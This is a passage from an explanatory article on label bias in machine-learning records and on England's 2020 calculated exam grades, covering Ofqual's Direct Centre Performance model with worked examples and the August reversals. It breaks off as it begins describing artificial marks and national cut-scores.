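# Biased records and algorithmic prediction: the United Kingdom's 2020 exam grades and the problem of label bias

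## What is a label, and in what ways can it be biased?

Label bias is a fault in the records from which predictive models learn. A model that predicts exam grades or loan defaults learns from records of past cases. If people or instruments recorded one group's cases less fairly than another's, the model can repeat that bias in every prediction it makes. The issue became widely known in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2020, when the authorities cancelled school exams, calculated grades partly from each school's past results, and withdrew those grades within days.

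Suresh and Guttag (2019) argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that the term "biased data" covers too many separate problems to help anyone solve them. At least four of those problems matter for school grades, and they call for different responses.

### How a model learns from past cases

Developers build most predictive models through supervised learning, in which a computer generalises from examples. Each example is a past case with features, which are the facts available beforehand (such as a pupil's earlier results or the name of the school), and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. Given a new pupil's features, the model then returns roughly the outcome recorded for similar pupils. Developers usually keep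 some labelled cases out of training for testing, so they use labels both to train the model and to measure its accuracy.

That double role explains why researchers call labels the "ground truth". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes this ground truth as what models learn to replicate. Labels are only occasionally the indisputable facts that the name suggests. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for medical data, includes objective measurements such as height among the sources of labels. It also includes expert opinions, instrument readings, the outputs of other algorithms and stand-in quantities, and warns that bias can enter through any of them.

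In automated essay marking, teachers' opinions are treated as ground truth only because developers have nothing better to score a model against. They collect essays that teachers have graded and train the model to give similar essays similar grades. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that such a model may smooth out inconsistencies between teachers, but it also makes a copy of their judgement look objective. The model may even reproduce the grades by a method no teacher would defend, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument is coherent.

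The teachers wanted to judge the quality of the writing. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urged computer scientists to adopt the term. Nobody can observe a construct such as teacher effectiveness directly, so people have to infer it from something they can observe, and the inference always rests on assumptions. Many American school districts estimate teacher effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores, which assumes that the scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective.

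The change in test scores is then a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for a construct nobody recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, in which the cost of care stands in for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and a supervisor's review for job performance. People choose most of these proxies because the data already exist. A proxy can do damage even when every entry is correct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical firm that uses past salary to measure the quality of its employees, and so builds existing pay gaps between men and women into its idea of merit.

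### Grades and exams in England

In English schools, the labels that matter most are exam grades. Pupils take GCSEs in a range of subjects at about 16, and many go on to take A levels, usually in three subjects, at about 18. The Actuaries Institute's *When the algorithm fails to make the grade* notes that A-level grades determine eligibility for university. A single grade can therefore decide where a pupil studies next.

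The Department for Education sets the content of each subject. Four exam boards develop the qualifications and award the grades, and they coordinate matters such as the summer timetable through a membership body, the Joint Council for Qualifications. The Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) regulates the boards. It dates from April 2010, covers England only, and reports to Parliament independently of the government. Ofqual decides which boards may offer GCSEs and A levels and writes the rules for assessing those qualifications. It has no direct authority over schools and can influence them only through the obligations it places on the boards.

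A grade is a proxy for what a pupil knows and can do in a subject, and an exam tests a sample of that in a few hours.

### Label bias

Label bias is a systematic gap between a label and the construct it is meant to measure, where the gap differs between groups. If teachers mistake untidy handwriting for weak thinking, and boys in their classes write less tidily than girls, boys will get lower marks for equally good essays.

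An erratic marker, too generous one day and too harsh the next, does less harm because random errors tend to cancel out. Suresh and Guttag note that, with enough data, a model trained on randomly noisy measurements ends up the same as one trained on correct measurements. This doesn't happen when the errors for one group are consistently too high or too low. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights reported on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still overstate the height difference between the sexes.

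Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, put the condition into symbols. Write $Y^*$ for the construct, $\tilde{Y}$ for the observed label and $G$ for the group. The labels are biased if, for some group $g_0$,

$$P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G = g_0) \neq P(Y^* = \tilde{Y} \mid G \neq g_0).$$

In words, the label matches the construct at a different rate inside the group than outside it. The formula misses some cases of label bias. If examiners marked one group 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low, the labels would be wrong equally often in both groups, so the two sides of the formula would be equal even though the marking was unfair. For marks on a scale, it is better to compare the average gap between mark and ability in each group.

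Li and colleagues also distinguish three ways the gap arises. The label may measure the wrong thing, as when a college uses class rank to stand for a student's future success. It may measure the right thing with an instrument that works less well for some people. For example, pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Finally, the label may be a human judgement that reflects the judge's prejudices. A teacher's grade can be biased in this third way, unlike the mark on a multiple-choice paper.

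A small example shows what a model does with such labels. Two groups of pupils, A and B, have the same average ability of 60 on a scale of 100. Within each group, abilities have a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of pupils lie within 10 points of the average. Past assessors marked group A correctly and took 5 points off everyone in group B. The model's only feature is the pupil's group.

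Many training procedures minimize the average squared error of the predictions. If the recorded marks in a group average $m$, the average squared error of predicting $c$ for everyone in it is $100 + (m - c)^2$, which is smallest when $c = m$. The model therefore predicts the average recorded mark.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability (the construct) | 60 | 60 |
| Average past mark (the label) | 60 | 55 |
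| Model's prediction | 60 | 55 |
| Average error against past marks | 0 | 0 |
| Average error against ability | 0 | −5 |

The developer never sees the last row, because nobody recorded ability. The marks kept back for testing came from the same assessors and are missing the same 5 points, so the model passes its test in both groups, with an average error of zero and an average squared error of 100. A model that predicted 60 for everybody would be right about both groups, but its average squared error in group B would be 125, so a developer who chose between the two models on their test results would reject the correct one.

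Adding more records from the same assessors does not correct biased labels. Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One finds that a smile detector fails more often on women and fixes it by adding pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also adds more women to his data, but the model does not improve, because its labels are human ratings and the new ratings come from the same source as the old.

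Li and colleagues found that collecting more data can make a model less fair. They took American census records in which the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000, and simulated a fairer construct by raising the share of women with a positive label to match the men's. They then let a model acquire new labels under a rule for improving fairness between the sexes. As data came in, the gap in accuracy between the sexes shrank when measured against the census labels but grew when measured against the simulated construct. By that second measure the model served women worse than men, although it had appeared to serve them better when judged by the census labels. Because the construct was simulated, the result shows that this can happen, but not how often.

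Ceccon and colleagues corrupted the training labels but not the test labels. Across seven datasets, they found that label bias had a larger effect on discrimination than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group.

### Historical bias

The records could show the same averages, 60 and 55, even if the assessors marked everyone correctly. Group B might average 55 because its school went two years without a qualified teacher in the subject. The model would still predict 60 and 55, but in this case its predictions would be correct.

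Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for inequality in the world that an accurate record preserves. They treat it as a moral complaint about the world that would remain even if measurement were perfect. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the pictures showed women would have been accurate, but people could still object to it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) makes a similar distinction for lawyers between data that pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers and data that reflect biases in society at large.

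Both stories produce identical records, so nobody can tell from the records which one is true. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that people rely on an assumption instead, often without noticing. They separate the construct space, which contains people's real differences in whatever matters for the decision, from the observed space, which contains those differences as measured. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the two spaces nearly coincide, so the 5-point gap is real. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the construct space, so the gap comes from the measurement.

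Evidence from outside the marks can favour one assumption over the other. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American candidates. That is a reason to distrust a gap in those scores, but it is little evidence about gaps in any other exam.

Whether a set of grades is biased also depends on the construct they are used to measure. A university that wants to know who is ready to start a physics degree this autumn can use group B's 55 as it stands. If it wants to know who would do best after equal teaching, it is using the same mark as a proxy for potential, and for that purpose the mark is too low. The historical bias then becomes label bias, although no examiner did anything wrong. Friedler and colleagues make the same point by contrasting admissions offices that care about ability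 at the time of application with those that care about potential at birth.

### Selective labels

Records can also mislead because some people are missing from them. A school might enter pupils for A-level further maths only if their teacher expects them to pass, which leaves it with no grades for the rest. If boys and girls in the year group are equally able but the teacher demands more of girls before entering them, the girls who sit the exam will be stronger on average than the boys who sit it. A model trained on these grades will predict higher grades for girls. Applied to the whole year group, it will overrate girls relative to boys, even though every grade in its training data was correct.

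Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formally stating the problem in 2017. Medical statisticians had known a closely related problem as verification bias since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the standard example of bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would turn up for trial if released. For detained defendants there is no outcome to record, and the judges who detained them may have acted on information that never entered the file. This problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data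 come from the same system of decisions that the new tool is supposed to improve.

### Judging a person by the group's record

The last fault can occur even when the labels are accurate. For example, a gifted pupil might attend a school where nobody has earned the top grade in chemistry for years. "Pupils from this school do not get the top grade in chemistry" is a fair summary of the past grades, but it is wrong as a prediction about this pupil. The philosopher Frederick Schauer, quoted in the chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, calls such rules "statistically sound but nonuniversal generalizations". The chapter's own example is a highly skilled driver of a red sports car who pays more for insurance because other owners of such cars crash often. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, adds that this kind of statistical discrimination need not involve any objectionable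 attitude, false belief or miscalculation.

Schauer doubts that the demand to be treated as an individual means much, because any prediction about one person draws on what happened to similar people. An insurer that fits a monitoring device to a driver's car still compares that driver with other monitored drivers. A skilled driver can fairly complain that the insurer left out relevant information, but the complaint is weaker if that information would have been difficult or expensive to collect. Some relevant information about a pupil is easy to collect, because the school already holds years of the pupil's own work.

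England's 2020 model exposed pupils directly to this fault. For larger entry groups, it set the expected spread of grades from the school's previous three years of results, as Science Focus' *A level results* explains. Suppose the assessors in the two-group example marked everyone correctly, so that the model predicts 60 for both groups and has no label bias. A pupil with an ability of 80 still gets a prediction of 60, losing 20 points, four times what the biased assessors took from group B. If abilities follow a bell curve, nearly a third of all pupils will get a prediction more than 10 points away from their ability.

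## What happened to exam grades in the United Kingdom in 2020?

Before the pandemic, neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual had a plan for cancelling a whole season of exams. Oldroyd (2025) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, that their contingency plans dealt with problems such as a flooded school or a leaked paper. Reforms since 2015 had also shifted most GCSE and A-level assessment to final exams, so without those exams most pupils would have few official marks. Exam boards would still have to award about 719,000 A-level and 5.2 million GCSE certificates in England.

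### Cancellation and the ministerial direction

On 16 March 2020, officials gave Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, three options. He could run the exams on time, delay them until September, or cancel them and award moderated teachers' grades. Moderation, or standardisation, means adjusting teachers' grades so that a B stands for the same level of work at every school. The officials recommended running the exams, which Ofqual also preferred. They warned that moderation would probably lower teachers' grades overall and lead to "a high level of challenge".

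Ofqual had suggested another fallback, in which schools would issue a leaving certificate with teachers' estimated grades and a short commentary, but the officials dropped it from their final list. In its statement to the inquiry, Ofqual (2025) recalled thinking that this might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge" than moderated grades. In another paper that week, Ofqual warned that some pupils always do much better or worse than their school expects, and that no statistical adjustment could allow for them. It also warned that people might think it had ignored the teachers and marked pupils down because of the previous year's results, as people roughly did in August, and that this "might be difficult to defend publicly".

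On 18 March ministers agreed to close schools to most pupils. At some point between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm that day, the government also decided to cancel the exams. Oldroyd's department has found no document that explains exactly how this decision was made, and believes it did not come from its officials' advice. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the closures at about 5 pm, and Williamson announced the cancellation. The four nations of the United Kingdom run separate school systems. Wales had cancelled its exams earlier that day, and Scotland and Northern Ireland cancelled theirs on 19 March.

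On 31 March, *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (Williamson, 2020) formally directed Ofqual's chief regulator on how grades should be awarded. Pupils should receive calculated grades that drew on their schools' judgements and other evidence. Ofqual should standardise those grades across schools and ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Pupils could appeal if exam boards had used the wrong data or misapplied the process, but not to overturn a teacher's judgement. Anyone unhappy with a calculated grade could sit an exam once schools reopened.

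The sentence about the distribution of grades had large consequences, because if the national share of A grades cannot rise, one more pupil can get an A only if another loses one. Ofqual had some discretion, since the law required it only to "have regard to" the minister's policy. But it also had its own duty to keep standards consistent from year to year, which the direction reinforced.

In England, Williamson set the aim, Ofqual designed the calculation, the exam boards ran it, and schools supplied the judgements. In the other nations, ministers gave the equivalent job to the Scottish Qualifications Authority, Qualifications Wales, and Northern Ireland's Council for the Curriculum, Examinations and Assessment. All four bodies used some mix of teachers' estimates, rankings of pupils and earlier results, according to *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the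 Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics.

The UK's exam authorities combined this evidence differently. The Scottish authority started from teachers' estimates and adjusted them where they were out of line with a school's record. For larger groups, Ofqual's model started from the school's record and used the teachers' ranking to decide who got which grade. Wales and Northern Ireland had better evidence for A levels because most pupils there had a recent official result of their own. They had sat AS exams a year earlier, and these still counted towards the final A-level grade, whereas England's reforms had separated the two qualifications.

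### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual (2020) opened a public consultation on 15 April and received 12,623 responses. Most respondents (89%) agreed with the aims of standardisation, but only 54% agreed that the fairest approach was to emphasise schools' past results. Among teachers' unions and representative groups, 45% supported the aims.

In early June schools submitted more than 5 million centre assessment grades (CAGs), each with the pupil's place in a rank order. A CAG was the school's judgement of the grade a pupil would most likely have achieved if teaching and exams had gone ahead. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. In a March paper, Ofqual had acknowledged that a ranking might also reflect things like punctuality or behaviour.

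The CAGs were much higher than any previous year's results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report on the process, gives the A-level figures for England:

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 results | 2020 CAGs |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 65% |

If Ofqual had accepted the centre assessment grades, the share of A* grades would have risen by about 80% in a single year. Universities and employers would have found it hard to compare the class of 2020 with earlier and later classes.

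Honest predictions could have produced these figures. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. A B is the most likely grade for each pupil, so a careful teacher submits ten Bs, but an exam would have produced about seven Bs and three Cs. The teacher cannot know which pupils would get the Cs, but the exam board can use a rank order to decide who gets them.

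Ofqual's main argument, however, was about fairness between schools. Some schools and colleges that normally got the full range of grades from A* to E had submitted nothing below an A. If two equally able pupils had applied for the same university course, the one from the more generous school would have had the better chance. Boards already deal with this problem in coursework by training teachers to mark to a common standard and then moderating the marks. In 2020 they had no time for the training, so schools varied in generosity even more than usual.

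In March, officials were more concerned about bias in teachers' predictions than about the risks of a statistical model. The department's review of research found that teachers often under-assessed Black pupils, although Ofqual judged the evidence on bias mixed. Ofqual's chair later repeated the concern, arguing in *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* that using teachers' assessments alone might worsen socio-economic disadvantage.

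These are good reasons for adjusting the CAGs, but they leave open how to do it. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) agreed that teachers' grades were likely to be too high, but objected that Ofqual had treated each school's ranking as exact. Rankings are uncertain, especially in the middle. A teacher may know who the best chemist in a class of 30 is, but can hardly be sure who is 14th and who 15th. The society thought that a different model could have given more weight to each pupil's own performance, perhaps with a somewhat larger rise in national results. Williamson had discouraged that trade-off in his direction.

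### Warnings before results day

The society had tried to say this in the spring, when it offered two statisticians for Ofqual's technical advisory group. Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement that the society thought would have stopped them from commenting on the chosen model for years. The society objected to the terms and never got an official answer.

The House of Commons Education Committee, which was already holding an inquiry into the effects of the pandemic on education, was also worried about both halves of the system. It published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) on 11 July. Its chair, Halfon, wrote in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* that the committee had heard concerns that teachers underestimate high-attaining pupils from poor backgrounds. The committee also said that the appeals process for pupils who suspected discrimination was not accessible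 to everyone, as The Sunday Post reported in *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn*.

Two warnings to the government were more specific. *Exam Results 2020*, a memo MacNamara (2020) wrote as deputy cabinet secretary a week after the grades were withdrawn, describes both. On 24 June Jon Coles, the head of a large group of schools and a former senior official in the department, pointed out that, except in very small groups, the model used teachers' rankings of pupils but ignored the grades they proposed. He put his concerns to Williamson in person on 15 July. On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which owns one of the exam boards, wrote that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 high-performing pupils who would lose out, and suggested passing their names to universities. The department passed the warning to Ofqual, and they left the problem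 to the appeals process.

MacNamara thought this was the wrong decision and that the authorities could have corrected many of the model's faults before results day. Ofqual had concluded in May that it could not help improving schools, or outstanding pupils at weak schools, without being unfair to others. That is true if every extra A has to be taken from another pupil. But even if all 4,000 of Oates's pupils took three A levels, they would hold less than 2% of the certificates. The government could have raised their grades without lowering anyone else's, and the national results would barely have changed. Helping every improving school would have been harder, because few schools improve steadily enough for anyone to predict the next year's results.

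### Results and reversals in August

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August. The Scottish Qualifications Authority had lowered about a quarter of teachers' estimates, and pupils and teachers protested. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, apologised on 10 August. The next day her government restored the teachers' estimates, and the authority then issued 75,000 new certificates.

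The Department for Education received England's A-level results on 9 August, four days before pupils were due to see them. That day Taylor (2020), in *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year*, told newspaper readers to expect the vast majority of grades to be within one grade of the CAG. Williamson kept the grades but added a new ground for appeal. Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, called the arrangement a "triple lock". Pupils could accept the calculated grade, appeal if they had done better in a valid mock exam, or sit the real exam in the autumn. Mocks are practice exams that schools run themselves, and Williamson acknowledged that some pupils had never taken a valid one.

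Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland received their A-level grades on 13 August. In England nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the CAGs. According to MacNamara, critics first attacked the advantage to independent schools, whose smaller classes were more likely to keep their teachers' grades. They then turned to the treatment of strong pupils at weak schools and to results that made no sense, such as a D in maths and an A in further maths, the harder subject.

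Pupils demonstrated in Westminster. Several pupils and the campaign group Good Law Project began seeking judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Johnson called the results "robust and dependable", and on 15 August Williamson promised "no U-turn, no change". That day Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. Taylor later told the Education Committee that Williamson had decided to withdraw them.

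The government gave way two days later. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* describes officials in a "war room" near Williamson's office, sitting around a flip chart about what to do about a U-turn. According to board minutes reported in Tes' *Revealed* (2020), Ofqual's board met three times in one day to discuss going back to the CAGs.

On 17 August, before any court had ruled, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor acknowledged the distress of pupils who had received results "for exams they never took". The Department for Education, announcing the change in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, blamed the standardisation process for "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Wales and Northern Ireland made the same change that day. The exam board AQA's *Summer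 results* (2020) explains that pupils in England received the centre assessment grade only if it was higher than the calculated grade, so nobody's grade went down.

The decision also covered GCSEs, so the results pupils received on 20 August already followed the new rule. It did not cover BTECs, the vocational courses that many pupils take alongside or instead of A levels. Pearson, which awards BTECs, decided to regrade them so that BTEC pupils would not fall behind. On 19 August, hours before the results were due, it told schools that about 200,000 pupils on lower-level courses would have to wait. It also reassessed about 250,000 higher-level grades that it had already issued.

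### Resignations and inquiries

Sally Collier resigned as chief regulator on 25 August. The next day Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, lost his job the same week. Williamson remained education secretary until the following year.

Ofqual had known about the problem of strong pupils at weak schools since May, and Williamson had asked it to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. MacNamara's provisional conclusions fit this record better than Johnson's phrase "mutant algorithm", which suggests that the calculation went wrong in a way nobody intended. In a memo written two days before Johnson's remark, she listed the department's decision to prioritise resisting higher grades as the first cause. She also blamed the model's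 treatment of outliers and its benefits for independent schools, and she doubted that the department had understood the technical side.

The Education Committee questioned Taylor on 2 September. He apologised to pupils, parents and teachers in his opening statement (Ofqual, 2020). The official response to the committee's July report appeared on 24 September, more than a month after the reversal. In November the committee wrote to Williamson with further concerns about Ofqual's independence from ministers.

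Johnson told the Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that the algorithm had not worked, the BBC reported. According to Schools Week, counsel read out messages from August 2020 in which Simon Case, then a senior official in Johnson's office, called the reversal "the most awful governing I think I've ever seen". Case found it especially frustrating because the same thing had just happened in Scotland.

The Royal Statistical Society asked for a review the day after the A-level results, and the Office for Statistics Regulation published one in March 2021. The Office examined why none of the four regulators' models had won public confidence, but chose not to judge whether any regulator had done well or badly. It accepted that the task was extremely difficult, since the regulators had little time, limited data and no earlier attempt to learn from. It also found that their staff had acted with honesty and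 integrity.

The watchdog still thought that the exam regulators could have made better choices. They had been very confident that a model could predict one grade for every pupil in every course while keeping national standards steady and disadvantaging no group. They had not told the public enough about how uncertain those predictions were. They released the full methods only on results day, and too few outside experts had tested them. Their staff mostly checked the results in bulk and relied on appeals to catch strange individual grades. The watchdog thought it was predictable that the press would find those cases.

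The watchdog also criticised the lack of public discussion about school history, which was a major input to the models in all four nations. Past grades contain known gaps between richer and poorer pupils. The regulators had checked whether these gaps widened in 2020 and found that they did not. Many people still believed that the models had disadvantaged poorer pupils, and the watchdog thought this belief was a key cause of the anger. The regulators' check could not have shown whether the belief was right, because a gap can stay the same size and still be unfair.

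The public was unfamiliar with the process, which made things worse. Exam boards use statistics to help set grade boundaries every year, but few people know this, so the 2020 system looked as if a machine had suddenly replaced examiners.

All four models failed despite their differences, which the watchdog found striking, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the failures were not independent. By 13 August, pupils in the other three nations had seen protests succeed in Scotland, and their ministers had to explain why the same remedy was wrong for them. Pupils in Scotland had no such example when the model there failed. The Scottish model started from teachers' estimates, so the outcry there cannot have come from Ofqual's decision to set most teachers' estimates aside.

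## How did England's model turn a school's past results into a pupil's grade?

Ofqual wanted a B to mean the same thing at every school, but teachers' estimates, called centre assessment grades (CAGs), varied too much. The simplest correction would have been to lower every CAG by the same amount until the national results looked normal. Ofqual rejected this because schools that had graded generously would have kept their advantage, while pupils at cautious schools would have been marked down for other schools' generosity.

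At the other extreme, exam boards could have predicted each pupil's A-level grades from that pupil's own GCSEs. The correlation between GCSE and A-level results is between 0.57 and 0.71, so GCSEs account for only about a third to a half of the variation in A-level results. Ofqual thought this relationship was too weak a basis for deciding one person's grade. It added that overriding teachers' rankings with such predictions might seem "akin to profiling".

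The method it chose, the Direct Centre Performance model (DCP), made predictions for each group of pupils taking one subject at one school. Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a one-page diagram from one of the exam boards, shows the main steps. The boards took the grades that the school's earlier pupils had achieved in the subject and adjusted them if the 2020 pupils looked stronger or weaker than those earlier pupils. They then assigned the adjusted grades to the 2020 pupils in the teachers' rank order.

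Ofqual's interim report works through an example school with 35 pupils taking one A level.

### The school's past grades

For A levels, the boards pooled three years of results, from 2017 to 2019. For most GCSEs they used two years, or one if the new version of the subject had its first exams in 2019. The example school had 89 A-level results in the subject:

| Grade | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | All three years | This grade or better |
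|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 38 |
| C | 9 | 11 | 8 | 28 | 66 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 79 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 85 |
| U | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 89 |

A U means "ungraded", which is a fail. The model uses the last column, converted to percentages, where $c_k$ is the share of past pupils who achieved grade $k$ or better. Here 17 of the 89 pupils achieved an A or better, so $c_A$ is 19.1%.

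Under the binding *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, exam boards had to use past grades as they stood after re-marking and appeals. Most grade changes at that stage are upward, so this slightly favoured the pupils of 2020.

### Adjusting for a stronger or weaker year group

A school's new pupils may be more or less able than its earlier ones. To allow for this, the model used prior attainment, meaning pupils' results in earlier national exams. For A levels this was a pupil's average GCSE grade, and for GCSEs it was their score in Key Stage 2 tests, which children take at about age 11.

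The boards divided A-level pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade. For each subject, they worked out what share of past pupils in each band had got each grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of pupils in the top band got an A or better, compared with 6.7% in the fifth band and 1.1% in the bottom band.

They used this national table to work out how the school's past pupils should have done. Of the 89 pupils, 85 had a usable GCSE record. Nine of these were in the top band, so about 7.1 of them ($9 \times 0.786$) should have got an A or better. The seven pupils in the second band add another 3.1. Over all ten bands, the total is about 16 out of 85, or 18.8%. This is $p_A$, the share of these pupils who would have got an A or better at an average English school.

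The boards repeated the calculation for the 35 pupils of 2020, 31 of whom had a usable GCSE record. The national table predicts that about seven of the 31 would get an A or better, so $q_A$ is 22.5%. The new year group is therefore stronger than its predecessors by 3.7 percentage points at grade A.

The final ingredient is the match rate, $r$, which measures how many pupils had a usable record. An A-level pupil counted as matched only if they were 18, had taken at least three GCSEs and appeared in both sets of data. The boards worked out this share for past pupils (0.96 in the example) and current pupils (0.89), and used the lower figure. The prediction for the school is then

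$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

The formula starts from the school's past distribution of grades and adds an adjustment for the change in its intake. This adjustment is multiplied by $r$, which is smaller when more pupils have no GCSE record. If no pupils could be matched to their GCSE records, $r$ is zero and the school gets its old distribution again.

For grade A, the calculation is $19.1 + 0.89 \times (22.5 - 18.8)$, which comes to 22.4%. The full results, in percentages, are:

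| Grade or better | Past results, $c$ | Expected of past pupils, $p$ | Expected of 2020 pupils, $q$ | Prediction, $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| A | 19.1 | 18.8 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| B | 42.7 | 38.3 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| C | 74.2 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| D | 88.8 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| E | 95.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 96.9 |

Ofqual's version contains two slips. Its early steps give 19.1 and 22.5 for grade A, as above, but the final sum uses 19.7 and 22.2 and gives 22.7%. The counts in the report support the earlier figures. The number of past pupils also changes from 89 to 91 partway through. Neither slip affects anyone's grade in the example.

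At this school, 74.2% of past pupils reached grade C, compared with the 62.6% expected from their GCSEs. The formula preserves that advantage because it uses the national table only to measure the change between year groups. For the same reason, a school whose past pupils had done worse than their GCSEs suggested carried that disadvantage into 2020.

Adding and subtracting percentages can produce impossible results, such as 101% of pupils passing. *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* required the boards to reset anything above 100% to 100% and anything below zero to zero. If the prediction for "A or better" was higher than the one for "B or better", the boards raised the "B or better" prediction to match.

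### Filling the grades in rank order

Teachers had ranked their pupils separately within each CAG, and the boards joined these rankings into one list per subject. In larger groups, this was the only use the model made of the CAGs. The boards then multiplied each predicted share by the number of pupils and rounded to the nearest whole pupil:

| Grade | Predicted share at this grade or better | Out of 35 pupils | Rounded | Places in the ranking |
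|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 2.8 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 22.4% | 7.8 | 8 | 4–8 |
| B | 47.5% | 16.6 | 17 | 9–17 |
| C | 79.1% | 27.7 | 28 | 18–28 |
| D | 92.3% | 32.3 | 32 | 29–32 |
| E | 96.9% | 33.9 | 34 | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The adjustment for a stronger year group raises eight of these pupils by one grade. They are the pupils ranked just below a grade boundary before the adjustment, and their own GCSE results need not be good. The pupil in 34th place moves from a U to an E because the year group as a whole had better GCSEs.

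The model predicts that 3.1% of the group will fail, which is about one pupil in 35, so the pupil ranked last, in 35th place, gets a U at this stage. This would happen even if the teacher had given that pupil a C and believed that everybody in the class would pass comfortably.

Because of rounding, a group gets a U whenever its predicted failures add up to more than half a pupil. In a group of 35, that takes a predicted failure rate of just over 1.4%. Even a school where nobody had failed in three years could receive a U if its new pupils had sufficiently weaker GCSEs than its earlier pupils.

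The same rounding can disadvantage a strong pupil at the top of the ranking. If the example school's six best past pupils had each got an A instead of an A*, its past share of A*s, $c_{A*}$, would be zero, and any A* would have to come from the adjustment for a stronger intake. That adjustment is $0.89 \times 1.3$, or about 1.2%, which is 0.4 of a pupil in a group of 35. This rounds to zero, so the best pupil in the school would provisionally get an A.

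One exceptional pupil would not change this. In the example's national table, 36.1% of top-band pupils got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band. Suppose the 2020 year group matches earlier ones, except that one top-band pupil replaces a fifth-band pupil. The expected number of A*s rises by about 0.36, which still rounds to zero. Two such pupils would be enough for one A*, which would go to the pupil the teachers had ranked first.

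This caution would be reasonable if GCSE results were the only evidence, because nearly two thirds of top-band pupils did not get an A*. But the teachers had seen the pupil's A-level work, and the only part of their judgement the model used was that this pupil ranked first. The model treated a first-placed pupil who was slightly ahead of the second the same as one who was the best the school had ever taught.

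*Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* provided a partial remedy. If a problem with the data concerned a few atypical pupils, the board could give those at the top of the ranking their CAGs, but only after the school had won an appeal about it.

The model also gives each school its expected results, with no allowance for luck. If each of the 31 matched pupils had exactly the chance of an A or better that the national table lists for their band, the number who got one would have a standard deviation of nearly two. The model awards this school eight such grades, but a real exam could easily have produced six or ten.

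### Invented marks and national cut-scores

These grades were still provisional, because the national results in a subject could be slightly too high or too low once the boards had combined every school's grades. In a normal year, the boards control national results by moving the grade boundaries, the marks that pupils need for each grade. Pupils had no marks in 2020, so the model generated artificial ones.

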